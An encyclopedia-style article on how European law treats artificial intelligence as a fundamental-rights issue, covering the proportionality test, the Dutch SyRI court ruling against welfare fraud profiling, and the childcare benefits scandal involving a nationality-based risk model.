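# Artificial intelligence as a fundamental-rights issue in Europe

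## Fundamental rights in European law and the bodies that invoke them

European institutions and campaign groups have mostly treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to rights that the law already protects, such as privacy, equality, dignity and access to a court. On this view, a welfare office that profiles claimants or a police force that scans faces in a railway station raises a familiar kind of legal question. Others, including many AI researchers, worry more about catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death or a loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered. Concern about catastrophic risk has been much less prominent in the European debate, and people disagree about why.

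"Fundamental rights" here means the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They largely correspond to those in an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but each text has its own court.

### The Charter and the Convention

The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties, so the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can strike down an EU law that conflicts with it. National courts also apply the Charter and refer unclear points to the Court of Justice. Article 51 binds the EU's own bodies in general, but the member states "only when they are implementing Union law" (European Union, 2016), so a city council comes under the Charter when it does something that an EU statute governs. Since the EU's data protection statute covers most handling of personal data, the Charter applies to much of what public bodies do with AI.

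The *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU but includes all 27 EU members. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. A person, a group or a non-governmental organisation can bring a case against a state if they claim to be victims of a violation themselves. They must first exhaust the remedies in their own country, and they have four months from the final decision there to apply. A final judgment binds the state that loses. In some countries, including the Netherlands, national judges can also set aside a statute that breaches the Convention, without waiting for a ruling from Strasbourg.

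Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives both the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection. The EU has never joined the Convention, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg. The Court of Justice rejected a draft accession agreement in Opinion 2/13 and has set a hearing on a revised draft for 7–8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler, 2026) urges the Court to reject this draft too, because it does not resolve the Court's earlier objection that Strasbourg judges would review foreign-policy acts that the Court of Justice has no power to review.

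Six rights come up again and again in disputes about AI.

| Right | Charter | Convention | A typical AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Art. 1 | no article of its own | Scoring people on their social behaviour |
| Private life | Art. 7 | Art. 8 | Face recognition in a public square |
| Data protection | Art. 8 | part of Art. 8 | Training a model on personal data without a legal basis |
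| Expression and information | Art. 11 | Art. 10 | Software that deletes lawful posts |
| Non-discrimination | Art. 21 | Art. 14 | Fraud profiling that singles out an ethnic group |
| Effective remedy | Art. 47 | Art. 13 | A refusal that no official can explain |

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) publishes the official explanations of the Charter. Its *Article 1* describes dignity as both a right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". Authorities must respect dignity even when they lawfully restrict another right. The ban on torture is also absolute, but privacy and data protection are not. Most of the argument about AI concerns how far a government or company may limit these two rights.

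Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so an applicant has to attach the complaint to one of them, usually the right to private life. Article 21 of the Charter also prohibits discrimination but can be invoked without another right, and its open list of grounds includes ethnic origin, disability, property and birth.

Judging the Charter's *Article 47 Right to an effective remedy and to a fair trial* points out that the Charter also goes further than the Convention on remedies, requiring one before a court rather than just "a national authority". A right to go to court is of little use to someone who cannot find out what to argue against. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes Hungarian immigration cases in which neither the foreign national nor the immigration office learns why the security agencies consider that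 person a threat. Hungary has argued that judges can read the secret file, but Matevžič, a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, replies that this does not enable the person to contest the allegations. The Court of Justice had already held in 2013 that a state may restrict the right to a remedy only as far as is strictly necessary. None of these cases involves AI, but a claimant who loses a benefit because of a score is in much the same position if the authority will not explain how the score was produced.

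Data protection is the fundamental right with the most extensive rules and enforcement behind it. Article 8 of the Charter requires that personal data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another basis in law. It also gives people the right to see and correct their data, and requires an independent authority to oversee compliance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, sets detailed duties for companies and public bodies. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. It may collect no more than its stated purpose requires, and it must tell people what it is doing with their data. People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, object to the processing or have the data deleted. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly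 serious effects on someone. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive covers police and criminal justice authorities.

### The proportionality test

Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limit on a right only if the limit is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, serves an objective of general interest or protects the rights of others, and is necessary and proportionate. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019) set a fixed order for checking these conditions, and the assessment stops if a measure fails one of them. The European Court of Human Rights applies similar conditions under Article 8(2) of the Convention.

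A hypothetical city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and wants software to give each one a fraud score. The software would combine twelve kinds of records, including wages, registered address, water use, debts and children's absences from school. Inspectors would then visit the 600 households with the highest scores each year. They now make 600 visits a year based on tip-offs and find fraud in 150 cases.

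A judge first establishes whether there is any interference with a right. According to the EDPS's one-page guide (2020), any collection, storage, use or disclosure of personal data counts as a limitation of the right to data protection. The city therefore plainly interferes with the rights of all 40,000 households when it merges their files, whether or not the software ever makes a mistake.

The next requirement is that the law permitting the scoring be accessible, and clear enough for residents to foresee what the city may do with their records. A clause that merely empowers the city to "combat abuse" would probably be too vague, and the review would end there. In *Benedik v. Slovenia*, where the police had obtained the identity of an internet subscriber, the Strasbourg court found the law unclear and did not consider whether the police had a legitimate aim.

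A measure compromises the essence of a right when it empties the right of its content. The EDPS admits that there is little case law on this. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights*, it had found that storing only the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) did not. The city's plan would probably pass this step unless residents had no legal means of seeing or correcting their records, which the Court also condemned in *Schrems*.

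Hardly any public body fails on the objective, and preventing benefit fraud is a valid one. The city has to state it precisely, though, because everything afterwards depends on it. A judge can measure the software against "finding households that conceal wages" much more easily than against "fighting fraud".

The city must then show that the plan is necessary, meaning that it works and that no less intrusive option would achieve the same goal. Suppose that in a pilot the twelve-record score leads inspectors to 180 cases of fraud in 600 visits, and that a simpler score, using only wages and registered address, leads them to 178. The twelve-record score then fails the necessity test, because adding data such as water bills and school absences finds only two more cases.

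The next step is to weigh what the city gains from the two-record version against what residents lose. The gain is 28 more cases a year than the tip-offs produce. The EDPS guidelines require this comparison with the present method, because the test is not properly done without assessing how well existing measures work. EDRi (2019), a network of digital rights groups, made the same demand in slightly stricter words in its comments on the draft. To assess the loss, the EDPS looks at scope (how many people), extent (what data, and for how long) and intensity (how precise a picture of private life the data allow). Detected fraud and privacy have no common unit, and two careful judges could disagree. If the loss outweighs the gain, the city can add safeguards and try again, for instance by scoring only new claims, deleting the scores after three months, or writing an expiry date into the rules.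 It would still have to answer separately for discrimination if the high scores fell mostly on families of foreign origin.

The invented figures also show how this reasoning differs from an estimate of accident risk. Inspectors make 450 fruitless visits a year using tip-offs and would make 420 using the twelve-record score. The software fails the test even though it would also catch more fraud, because the city has no sufficient reason to go through 40,000 households' water bills and school records. A rights lawyer would object to the scheme even if it worked exactly as planned. Probabilities help establish whether a measure is effective and how heavily it weighs on people, but a low chance of malfunction does not in itself justify the measure, and whoever interferes with a right must still show that the interference is necessary.

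### The institutions and the rights organisations

The European Commission proposes EU laws and can take member states to court for breaking them. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend and adopt the proposals. Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs handles data protection and policing. It shared the lead with the internal market committee on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The governments in the Council run police forces and intelligence services, and they have tended to want wider exceptions for surveillance than Parliament has.

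Parliament and the Council must agree on an identical text. They usually do so in trilogues, which Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) defines as informal meetings of representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. A few negotiators reach a deal there, and each institution then approves it under its own procedures.

The data protection authorities, which are independent national regulators, are mainly responsible for enforcing the GDPR. They investigate complaints, order organisations to stop processing data, and impose fines. FRA credits the GDPR with strengthening their role. Their heads sit on the European Data Protection Board, which issues common guidelines and can settle disputes between authorities with a binding decision. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions in the same way, and its *Developing a 'toolkit' for assessing the necessity of measures*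 (2016) also cites its duty to advise them. The EU set up FRA in 2007, in the European Commission's words, "to provide assistance and expertise on fundamental rights". FRA does research and gives opinions, but it cannot hear an individual's complaint or fine anyone.

The rights organisations have no formal powers at all, apart from those that any litigant or complainant has. Four names recur:

- European Digital Rights (EDRi), based in Brussels, is a network of national digital rights groups. It coordinates their campaigns and comments on draft laws.
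- Access Now works worldwide. It lobbies governments and runs a helpline for activists and journalists whose devices or accounts come under attack.
- AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates how companies and public authorities use automated decision-making.
- Amnesty International, the oldest and by far the largest of the four, brings the methods of human rights investigation to technology: interviews with those affected, document research, published findings of violations.

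They often act together. When the trilogue on the AI Act began in 2023, these four and nine other groups drafted Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, and more than a hundred others signed it, including associations of migrants, refugees and sex workers. They asked for bans, above all on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their faces or bodies) in public places. They also wanted procedural rights, such as notice that an AI system had contributed to a decision, a right to complain to a national authority, and a right for public interest groups to bring complaints of their own.

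Some civil society groups go to court. The longest-running example is litigation over data retention laws, which require phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, recount that two such Belgian laws were struck down after rulings of the Court of Justice. Civil society groups, including an EDRi member, are now challenging a third, from 2022. It limits retention to certain areas, but Berthélémy and Lund, who both work for digital rights groups, object that these areas cover almost the whole country. Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in 2024. Such litigation is slow and the groups do not always win, but a Court of Justice ruling on one country's law can constrain governments across the EU.

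### Four ways of framing AI

Framing a technology means choosing which problem it is said to pose. Someone who frames AI as a fundamental-rights issue looks for a person whose rights a company or government has limited, and wants a justification and a remedy. At least three other frames compete with this one in Europe.

Product safety is the oldest of them in EU law. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have to show that a product meets safety requirements before they sell it, and regulators think in terms of defects, injuries and tests. This approach suits an AI surgical robot very well but the invented city less well, because the city's software could pass every technical test and still be something that should not be used to read school records.

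People who frame AI as a question of competitiveness worry that Europe will fall behind American and Chinese firms. They argue that heavy rules hurt small European companies most, and that if Europe builds no AI of its own, it will end up using systems designed to other people's standards. They can also appeal to the Charter, since Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business.

People who frame AI as a catastrophic risk focus on the most capable models and what they might do, or help someone do, on a very large scale. Their main concerns are estimating the probability of an event that has never happened and preventing it, since no court can offer a remedy afterwards.

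The European Commission holds several of these views at once. On its *AI Act* page, it promises that its measures will guarantee safety and fundamental rights and also strengthen investment and innovation. To explain why Europe needs rules on AI, it gives the examples of an unfair hiring decision and an application for a public benefit.

Still, the choice of frame affects what people notice. The city's fraud score is a serious matter for a rights lawyer but of no interest to someone worried about human extinction. That person would worry more about a very powerful model that a company is still testing in its laboratory. Such a model may have made no decision about anybody, so a lawyer would struggle to find the victim whom the Strasbourg court requires, or an interference that needs justifying, beyond the use of personal data in training. The Charter and the Convention do not rule the subject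 out. Both protect the right to life, and the Charter's preamble refers to responsibilities towards "future generations".

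## The Dutch court ruling against the SyRI fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (System Risk Indication), or SyRI, to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) calls this one of the first times that Article 8 was used to stop an automated welfare system.

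### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies were linking files long before a statute mentioned SyRI. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they checked the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), the reasoning was that someone who uses very little water may be living with a partner elsewhere, and so have no right to the higher benefit for single people, although a broken meter could also explain the low figure. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the linking into a closed environment known as the black box.

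The practice got its own legal basis in 2014, in Section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies for work and income. A government decree filled in the details. According to an OpenGlobalRights article by the head of a New York University project that later supported the case, the bill passed without meaningful debate, and several legislators had trouble remembering it when a newspaper asked.

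The decree listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could combine. They included a person's work, taxes, property, debts, pension, benefits, fines, place of residence, student finance and civic integration duties. The only health insurance data the agencies could use was whether a person was insured.

A project began when two or more agencies, such as a city council and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI. Their request had to specify the data, the indicators of fraud and the risk model. The Minister took advice from a national steering group and announced the start date in the Government Gazette. The agencies then sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data for municipalities. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the combined file against the risk model. Each indicator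 was worth a number of points, with more for rarer circumstances. A total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit.

The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who discarded those they considered false. The Minister then issued a risk report on each remaining person, marking them as worth investigating. A report could not by itself justify a sanction, but it stayed in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could request it. People learned they were in the register only if they asked or if an investigation followed.

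### Where the government used it, and what it found

From 2015 the government announced five SyRI projects: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. AlgorithmWatch reports that only two went ahead. DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019) reports that one of the Rotterdam projects ended early in the summer of 2019. That year, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that SyRI had not detected any new cases of fraud.

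The fullest record comes from Capelle, a town of about 66,000 people next to Rotterdam. *Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel* (2018), the official report by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, describes a neighbourhood project in which inspectors examined 113 addresses. SyRI was running late, so the inspectors started without it, using addresses from the agencies' own records and from what the report calls professional intuition. The town ended 15 welfare benefits, and the savings, repayments and fines that the agencies reported add up to just under €500,000.

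Critics at first mistakenly attributed the 113 files to SyRI and pointed out that 62 had revealed no violation. State Secretary Tamara van Ark corrected the mistake in written answers to an opposition MP, published as Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2018). SyRI had separately produced 137 risk reports, which led to 41 addresses. Van Ark also admitted that the Inlichtingenbureau had destroyed the source files from Capelle and Eindhoven almost a year and a half late, although the rules allowed it four weeks.

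In Buitenweg and Van Ark's second exchange (2019), the State Secretary said that the 41 addresses had played no part in the investigations because someone had filled in data fields wrongly. A draft of the Capelle report gave another reason, that most of the signals repeated what the agencies already knew. The final version omitted this passage, and in Buitenweg and Van Ark's third exchange (2020) she conceded that she could not find out why. As far as she could determine, no SyRI report in Capelle had led to an investigation.

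### Who sued, and why

A coalition sued the State in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (a civil rights platform), the foundation Privacy First, an association of psychotherapists' practices, a national council of benefit claimants and two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined later. The plaintiffs relied mainly on Article 8 of the Convention, and also on the Charter, the GDPR and the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

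The court declared the claims of the council and the writers inadmissible. The writers had not shown a concrete link between SyRI and their own data, which was hard to do because people were not told when SyRI processed their files. The case continued without these claimants because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public.

The SyRI case began as a fairly ordinary privacy case. The OpenGlobalRights article credits the union and the United Nations with shifting attention to the treatment of poor people. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a brief in September 2019. He accepted that welfare fraud exists and that governments may punish it, but objected to the choice of targets. He wrote that running SyRI on a whole neighbourhood was "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door", and that people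 in better-off areas faced nothing similar. He added that a comparable system aimed at tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2020) also quotes his warning of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society".

At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

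### The judgment, step by step

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, but they disagreed about what kind of system it was. The claimants described a dragnet that relied on deep learning and data mining, while the State described a comparison of existing files using a "simple decision tree". The judges could not check either description because the State had withheld the risk model and the indicators from both the court and the public. They still concluded that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if it led to no investigation.

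The court did not decide whether the legislation was accessible and foreseeable enough. It followed *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about stored fingerprints and DNA, in which the European Court of Human Rights had also moved directly to whether the interference was necessary. Appelman and colleagues doubt that this was warranted. They think it gives the government's secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that safeguards can repair.

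The State won the next two points, legitimate aim and pressing need. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. The claimants argued that there was no pressing need for SyRI, because its projects had produced nothing and stricter checks on new applications would work better. The court rejected this argument, citing the State's uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It found nothing in the Strasbourg case law that required proof of effectiveness in advance. The EDPS's comparison with existing methods is a stricter test, and SyRI might well have failed it on the Capelle figures.

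The State lost on the last step because the court found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between its aim and its intrusion into private life. In assessing that balance, the court read three principles of EU data protection law into Article 8: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than those purposes require).

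On transparency, the judges found that the legislation did not reveal which facts could justify a suspicion, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. The parliamentary papers gave only a few examples, such as a claimant whose bank balance had grown exponentially within a year. The State told the court that its indicators had worked in practice, but it gave no evidence that anyone could check. A person with a risk report would therefore struggle to contest it, and the many residents without one could not find out whether the State had processed their data on proper grounds.

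On the other two principles, the court considered the purposes of the law specific enough but objected to the quantity of data and the lack of independent control. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. Each agency assessed only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The State had carried out only one data protection impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it had not done one for each project when there had been only five.

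### Secrecy and the evasion argument

Secrecy was the main reason the court found SyRI unlawful, but the court weighed it together with the volume of data and the missing oversight. It objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of safeguards to compensate for it. A secret model might therefore presumably be lawful if an independent body inspected it thoroughly before use.

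The claimants won without proving that SyRI had wronged anybody. Because the State kept the system's workings secret, it could not provide the evidence it needed to justify the interference with private life. This reasoning does not depend on the details of SyRI, and it could cause at least as much difficulty for authorities that use machine learning. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had already warned that an authority relying on a self-learning system may be unable to give proper reasons for its decisions.

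Van Ark had defended the government's secrecy in 2018, telling parliament that publishing SyRI's data files and methods would let offenders adapt their behaviour, and that undisturbed investigation mattered more than openness. The court did not reject this argument or estimate how much fraud would go undetected after disclosure. It called the secrecy a deliberate choice by the State and let the State bear the consequences. It also refused to order the release of the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle, partly because the claimants could ask for them in a separate administrative procedure.

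AlgorithmWatch goes further, arguing that many indicators were already known and that hardly anyone would leave a tap running to protect a fraudulent benefit. The example is not very convincing, since water is cheap. Ronald Huissen of the Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten gave a better reply. A senior ministry official had defended SyRI with the case of someone who receives a rent allowance for a house they own. Huissen pointed out that the government already knows who owns which house and could check before it pays, which works just as well when everyone knows about it.

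### What the court left undecided

The court saw a risk that SyRI might inadvertently make links based on poverty or an immigrant background, but it did not find that the system discriminated. Without the indicators, it could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. It also held that using SyRI only in problem districts is not necessarily disproportionate. The concern about bias had some basis, since the Capelle report lists single-parent families and migrant workers among the groups the wider project targeted. It remains unknown whether the risk model used such traits. Appelman and colleagues welcome the court's attention to bias but worry about treating it as a matter of transparency, as though better technical information could settle a largely political question about how a state treats people on benefits.

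The court did not establish that SyRI used machine learning, and a points system with a threshold can be very simple software. The court assumed the government was right that SyRI involved no deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the law allowed both. The press report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* (2020) therefore goes beyond the judgment when it calls SyRI artificial intelligence.

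The judges also declined to rule separately on the GDPR. The claimants had argued that a risk report was a fully automated decision of the kind that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, but the court saw no need to decide this once it had found a breach of the Convention. Appelman and colleagues criticise the court for using principles from an EU regulation to interpret a Council of Europe treaty when it could have applied the regulation directly. They suspect that the judges wanted to avoid the technical analysis and a possible referral to the EU Court of Justice. The judgment gave other authorities little guidance on when Article 22 covers a risk score.

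The ruling was much narrower than some accounts suggest, such as Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, which says the government "must stop profiling citizens" by large-scale data analysis to trace benefits fraud. The judges agreed with the State that it should use new technology against fraud, and they held that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8. They distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had accepted the linking of a few files on objective criteria. They removed the binding effect of only Section 65 and the matching chapter of the decree. Section 64, under which agencies exchange data to fight fraud, remained in force, and the Capelle agencies had selected their 113 files under that section.

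### After the ruling

The government did not appeal. Van Ark explained why in a letter of 23 April 2020, which the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published as *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). She wrote that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective and that no projects were running. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards, and risk-based checks and the joint inspection teams would continue in the meantime. Without an appeal, the government avoided a possible defeat in a higher court, but no higher court confirmed the ruling's reasoning.

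Rights organisations nevertheless presented the case as a model. Privacy International's *The SyRI case* calls it a landmark for benefit claimants around the world, and Alston described it as a strong precedent for other courts. A Dutch district court cannot bind judges in other countries, so the ruling could serve them only as an example. It had some direct influence in the Netherlands, where the employee insurance agency and the tax authority reassessed their own fraud-detection systems, according to AlgorithmWatch. The association of municipalities also warned its members to stop using the Fraudescorekaart, a scorecard for welfare claimants, though FNV reports that five continued to use it.

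Less than a week after Van Ark's letter, the government sent parliament a bill, known by its Dutch initials as the WGS, on data processing by partnerships of public and private bodies. In an open letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the coalition that had brought the SyRI case argued that the bill had even fewer limits than SyRI, since ministers could create new partnerships by decree. It cited the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different system, as a warning that opaque data analysis could harm innocent people. Other critics called the bill "Super SyRI".

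Parliament amended the bill twice. The version before the Senate in 2021 concerned financial fraud, money laundering, organised crime and complex health and safety cases, but Appelman and colleagues point out that a decree could still extend it to social welfare. The judges had spoken of a "special responsibility" to strike the right balance when the State applies new technology. Appelman and colleagues argue that a framework law that leaves most details to later decrees gives parliament little chance to strike that balance.

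Municipalities profiled residents without waiting for a new statute. A year after the judgment, NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reported on an investigation by the broadcaster NOS and its regional partners. Some of the 25 used the profiles to reach people in debt before it was too late. Others, including Nissewaard and Deventer, drew up risk profiles of people on social assistance.

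## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2018, had tens of thousands of victims, whereas the plaintiffs in the SyRI case won without showing that the system had harmed anyone. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded back money they had spent on childcare. Because it also used an algorithm that took nationality into account, people across Europe now cite the scandal as an example of how AI can violate rights. Most of the harm, however, came from rules and decisions that would have ruined families even without any software.

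### How a small error became a large debt

Under a scheme introduced in 2005, the Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so a parent may have to repay money despite doing nothing wrong.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch government adopted increasingly harsh policies against fraud from 2011. A mistake such as a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed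 a proportionate reduction.

A second rule made the debt harder to pay. Parents officials had labelled fraudsters also counted as having acted with intent or gross negligence if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked individual cases, and parents classified this way could not repay in instalments. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold simply to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. It was also under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods.

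### One family's file

The following family is a composite and the amounts are invented, but the steps follow rules and practices that Amnesty or the Dutch data protection authority documented.

A single mother with a Ghanaian passport lives legally in the Netherlands. In 2016, childcare for her two children costs €15,000. She receives 90% of this, or €13,500, and should pay the remaining €1,500 herself, but she pays only €1,300.

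In spring 2017 she reports a change in her childcare hours. The tax authority's risk-classification model, a self-learning algorithm in use since 2013, scores her file along with all the other applications and changes that month. Its dozens of indicators include the number of children and whether the applicant is Dutch. Her score is among the 100 highest, so her payments stop and an official checks the file by hand. The official cannot see what produced the score, but finds the missing €200 and labels her a fraudster.

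She now has to repay €13,500. If the tax authority had reimbursed 90% of the €14,800 that the childcare provider received, she would have been entitled to €13,320 and owed €180. Because her debt is above €3,000, she has to repay it all at once. She asks what she did wrong and gets no answer. If she goes to court in 2017, the judges apply the same all-or-nothing rule. Meanwhile, she must pay the full cost of childcare herself or give up her job.

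A well-paid parent with the same childcare bill and the same €200 gap would have received only €5,000 and had to return all of it. The rule therefore cost poorer families more, whether an official or an algorithm selected them for a check.

### What the regulator found about nationality

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began to investigate after a tip in April 2017. In its decision of 25 November 2021 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*), it fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for three separate uses of nationality data. The minister did not dispute the facts.

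| Use of nationality | Period covered by the fine | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the second nationality of Dutch citizens | January 2016 – June 2020 | Unlawful |
| "Dutch or not" as an indicator in the risk model | March 2016 – October 2018 | Unlawful and discriminatory |
| Searches for organised fraud | January 2016 – February 2019 | Unlawful and discriminatory |

Dutch citizens qualify for childcare benefits regardless of any other nationality they hold, so the tax authority did not need to know about a second nationality. In May 2018, its system still recorded more than one nationality for 1.4 million people.

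The risk model's indicator for Dutch nationality failed the necessity test. The tax authority needed to know whether applicants were eligible, but many people without Dutch nationality are. The regulator pointed out that a more precise indicator could also have counted EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. Officials had added the cruder indicator because of what they had found in earlier checks, and relying on such findings can reinforce past bias.

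The third use was in database searches for organised fraud, which did not involve the model. Between May 2018 and February 2019, officials ran 213 searches that retrieved applicants' nationality. In 2014 they had also requested data on everyone of Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and made a similar request about Bulgarians. The results included 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit. The tax authority argued that a shared nationality could point to organised abuse, but the regulator found no support for this in the searches, and the tax authority admitted it had gone too far.

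Some summaries conflate these findings. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, for instance, reports that the regulator deemed the processing of dual nationality discriminatory. In the decision, the regulator applied its finding of discrimination to the model and the fraud searches. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch, so a Dutch citizen who also had a Moroccan passport got no extra points from the nationality indicator, although officials could still single that person out in a search.

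In April 2022 the regulator fined the ministry another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list held data on 270,000 people, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. It included some of the childcare benefit parents but also many other people (DutchNews, 2022). WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. These written instructions were discriminatory and did not depend on an algorithm.

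### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

The model cannot have picked out most of the 42,000 parents who had come forward as victims by mid-2021. A rough estimate from the regulator's figures, at 100 files a month, is that it selected about 3,100 in the 31 months or so during which it is known to have used nationality. Even if it had run at that rate from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it would have selected 8,400, and not every check ended in an accusation. Many parents came under suspicion in other ways, for example because officials were investigating their childminding agency. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 such families in 2017.

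Amnesty International's report calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), is less careful. It describes the algorithm and then says that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result".

Amnesty's main objections to the model hold regardless of the number of victims. Officials could not see why a file had scored highly, and the algorithm could change without anyone reprogramming it. The tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights beforehand, and parents could not contest a score that nobody could explain to them. The judges found much the same faults in SyRI.

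Amnesty also calls the use of the model racial profiling, arguing that using nationality reveals an assumption about ethnicity and crime. This goes further than the regulator's finding of discrimination by nationality. The model treated German and Ghanaian nationality alike, so the evidence for racial profiling seems stronger in the officials' searches and in the instructions about appearance.

The model was still harmful, because it gave foreign parents a higher chance of being checked when a check could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. Removing the nationality indicator would only have changed which families faced that risk, whereas under a proportionate repayment rule the mother in the example would have lost €180.

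### The inquiry, the resignation and the compensation

In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. A parliamentary committee examined the affair in 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December. The committee gave the algorithm a fairly small place in its account. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it for years.

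Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. It stayed on as a caretaker, Rutte's party won the most seats in the March election, and he led the next government.

The government offered each victim at least €30,000, and more if their financial loss was greater. According to Amnesty, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents had received this by June 2021, and the government had also granted payments to about 70,000 children. Amnesty objected that the scheme did not specifically compensate for discrimination. Compensation is still going on, and the Dutch cabinet that took office in 2026 has a state secretary for it, Sandra Palmen. In 2017, as a lawyer at the tax authority, she had advised the authority to compensate a group of parents.

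### How the scandal entered the European debate

Amnesty published its report in October 2021, six months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and presented it at a side meeting of the UN General Assembly (DutchNews, 2021). Amnesty called for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in fraud scoring, a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions with legal effect, and binding human rights impact assessments. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* presented the findings and demands to EDRi's readers. Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the data protection authority, also said that processing "with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination.

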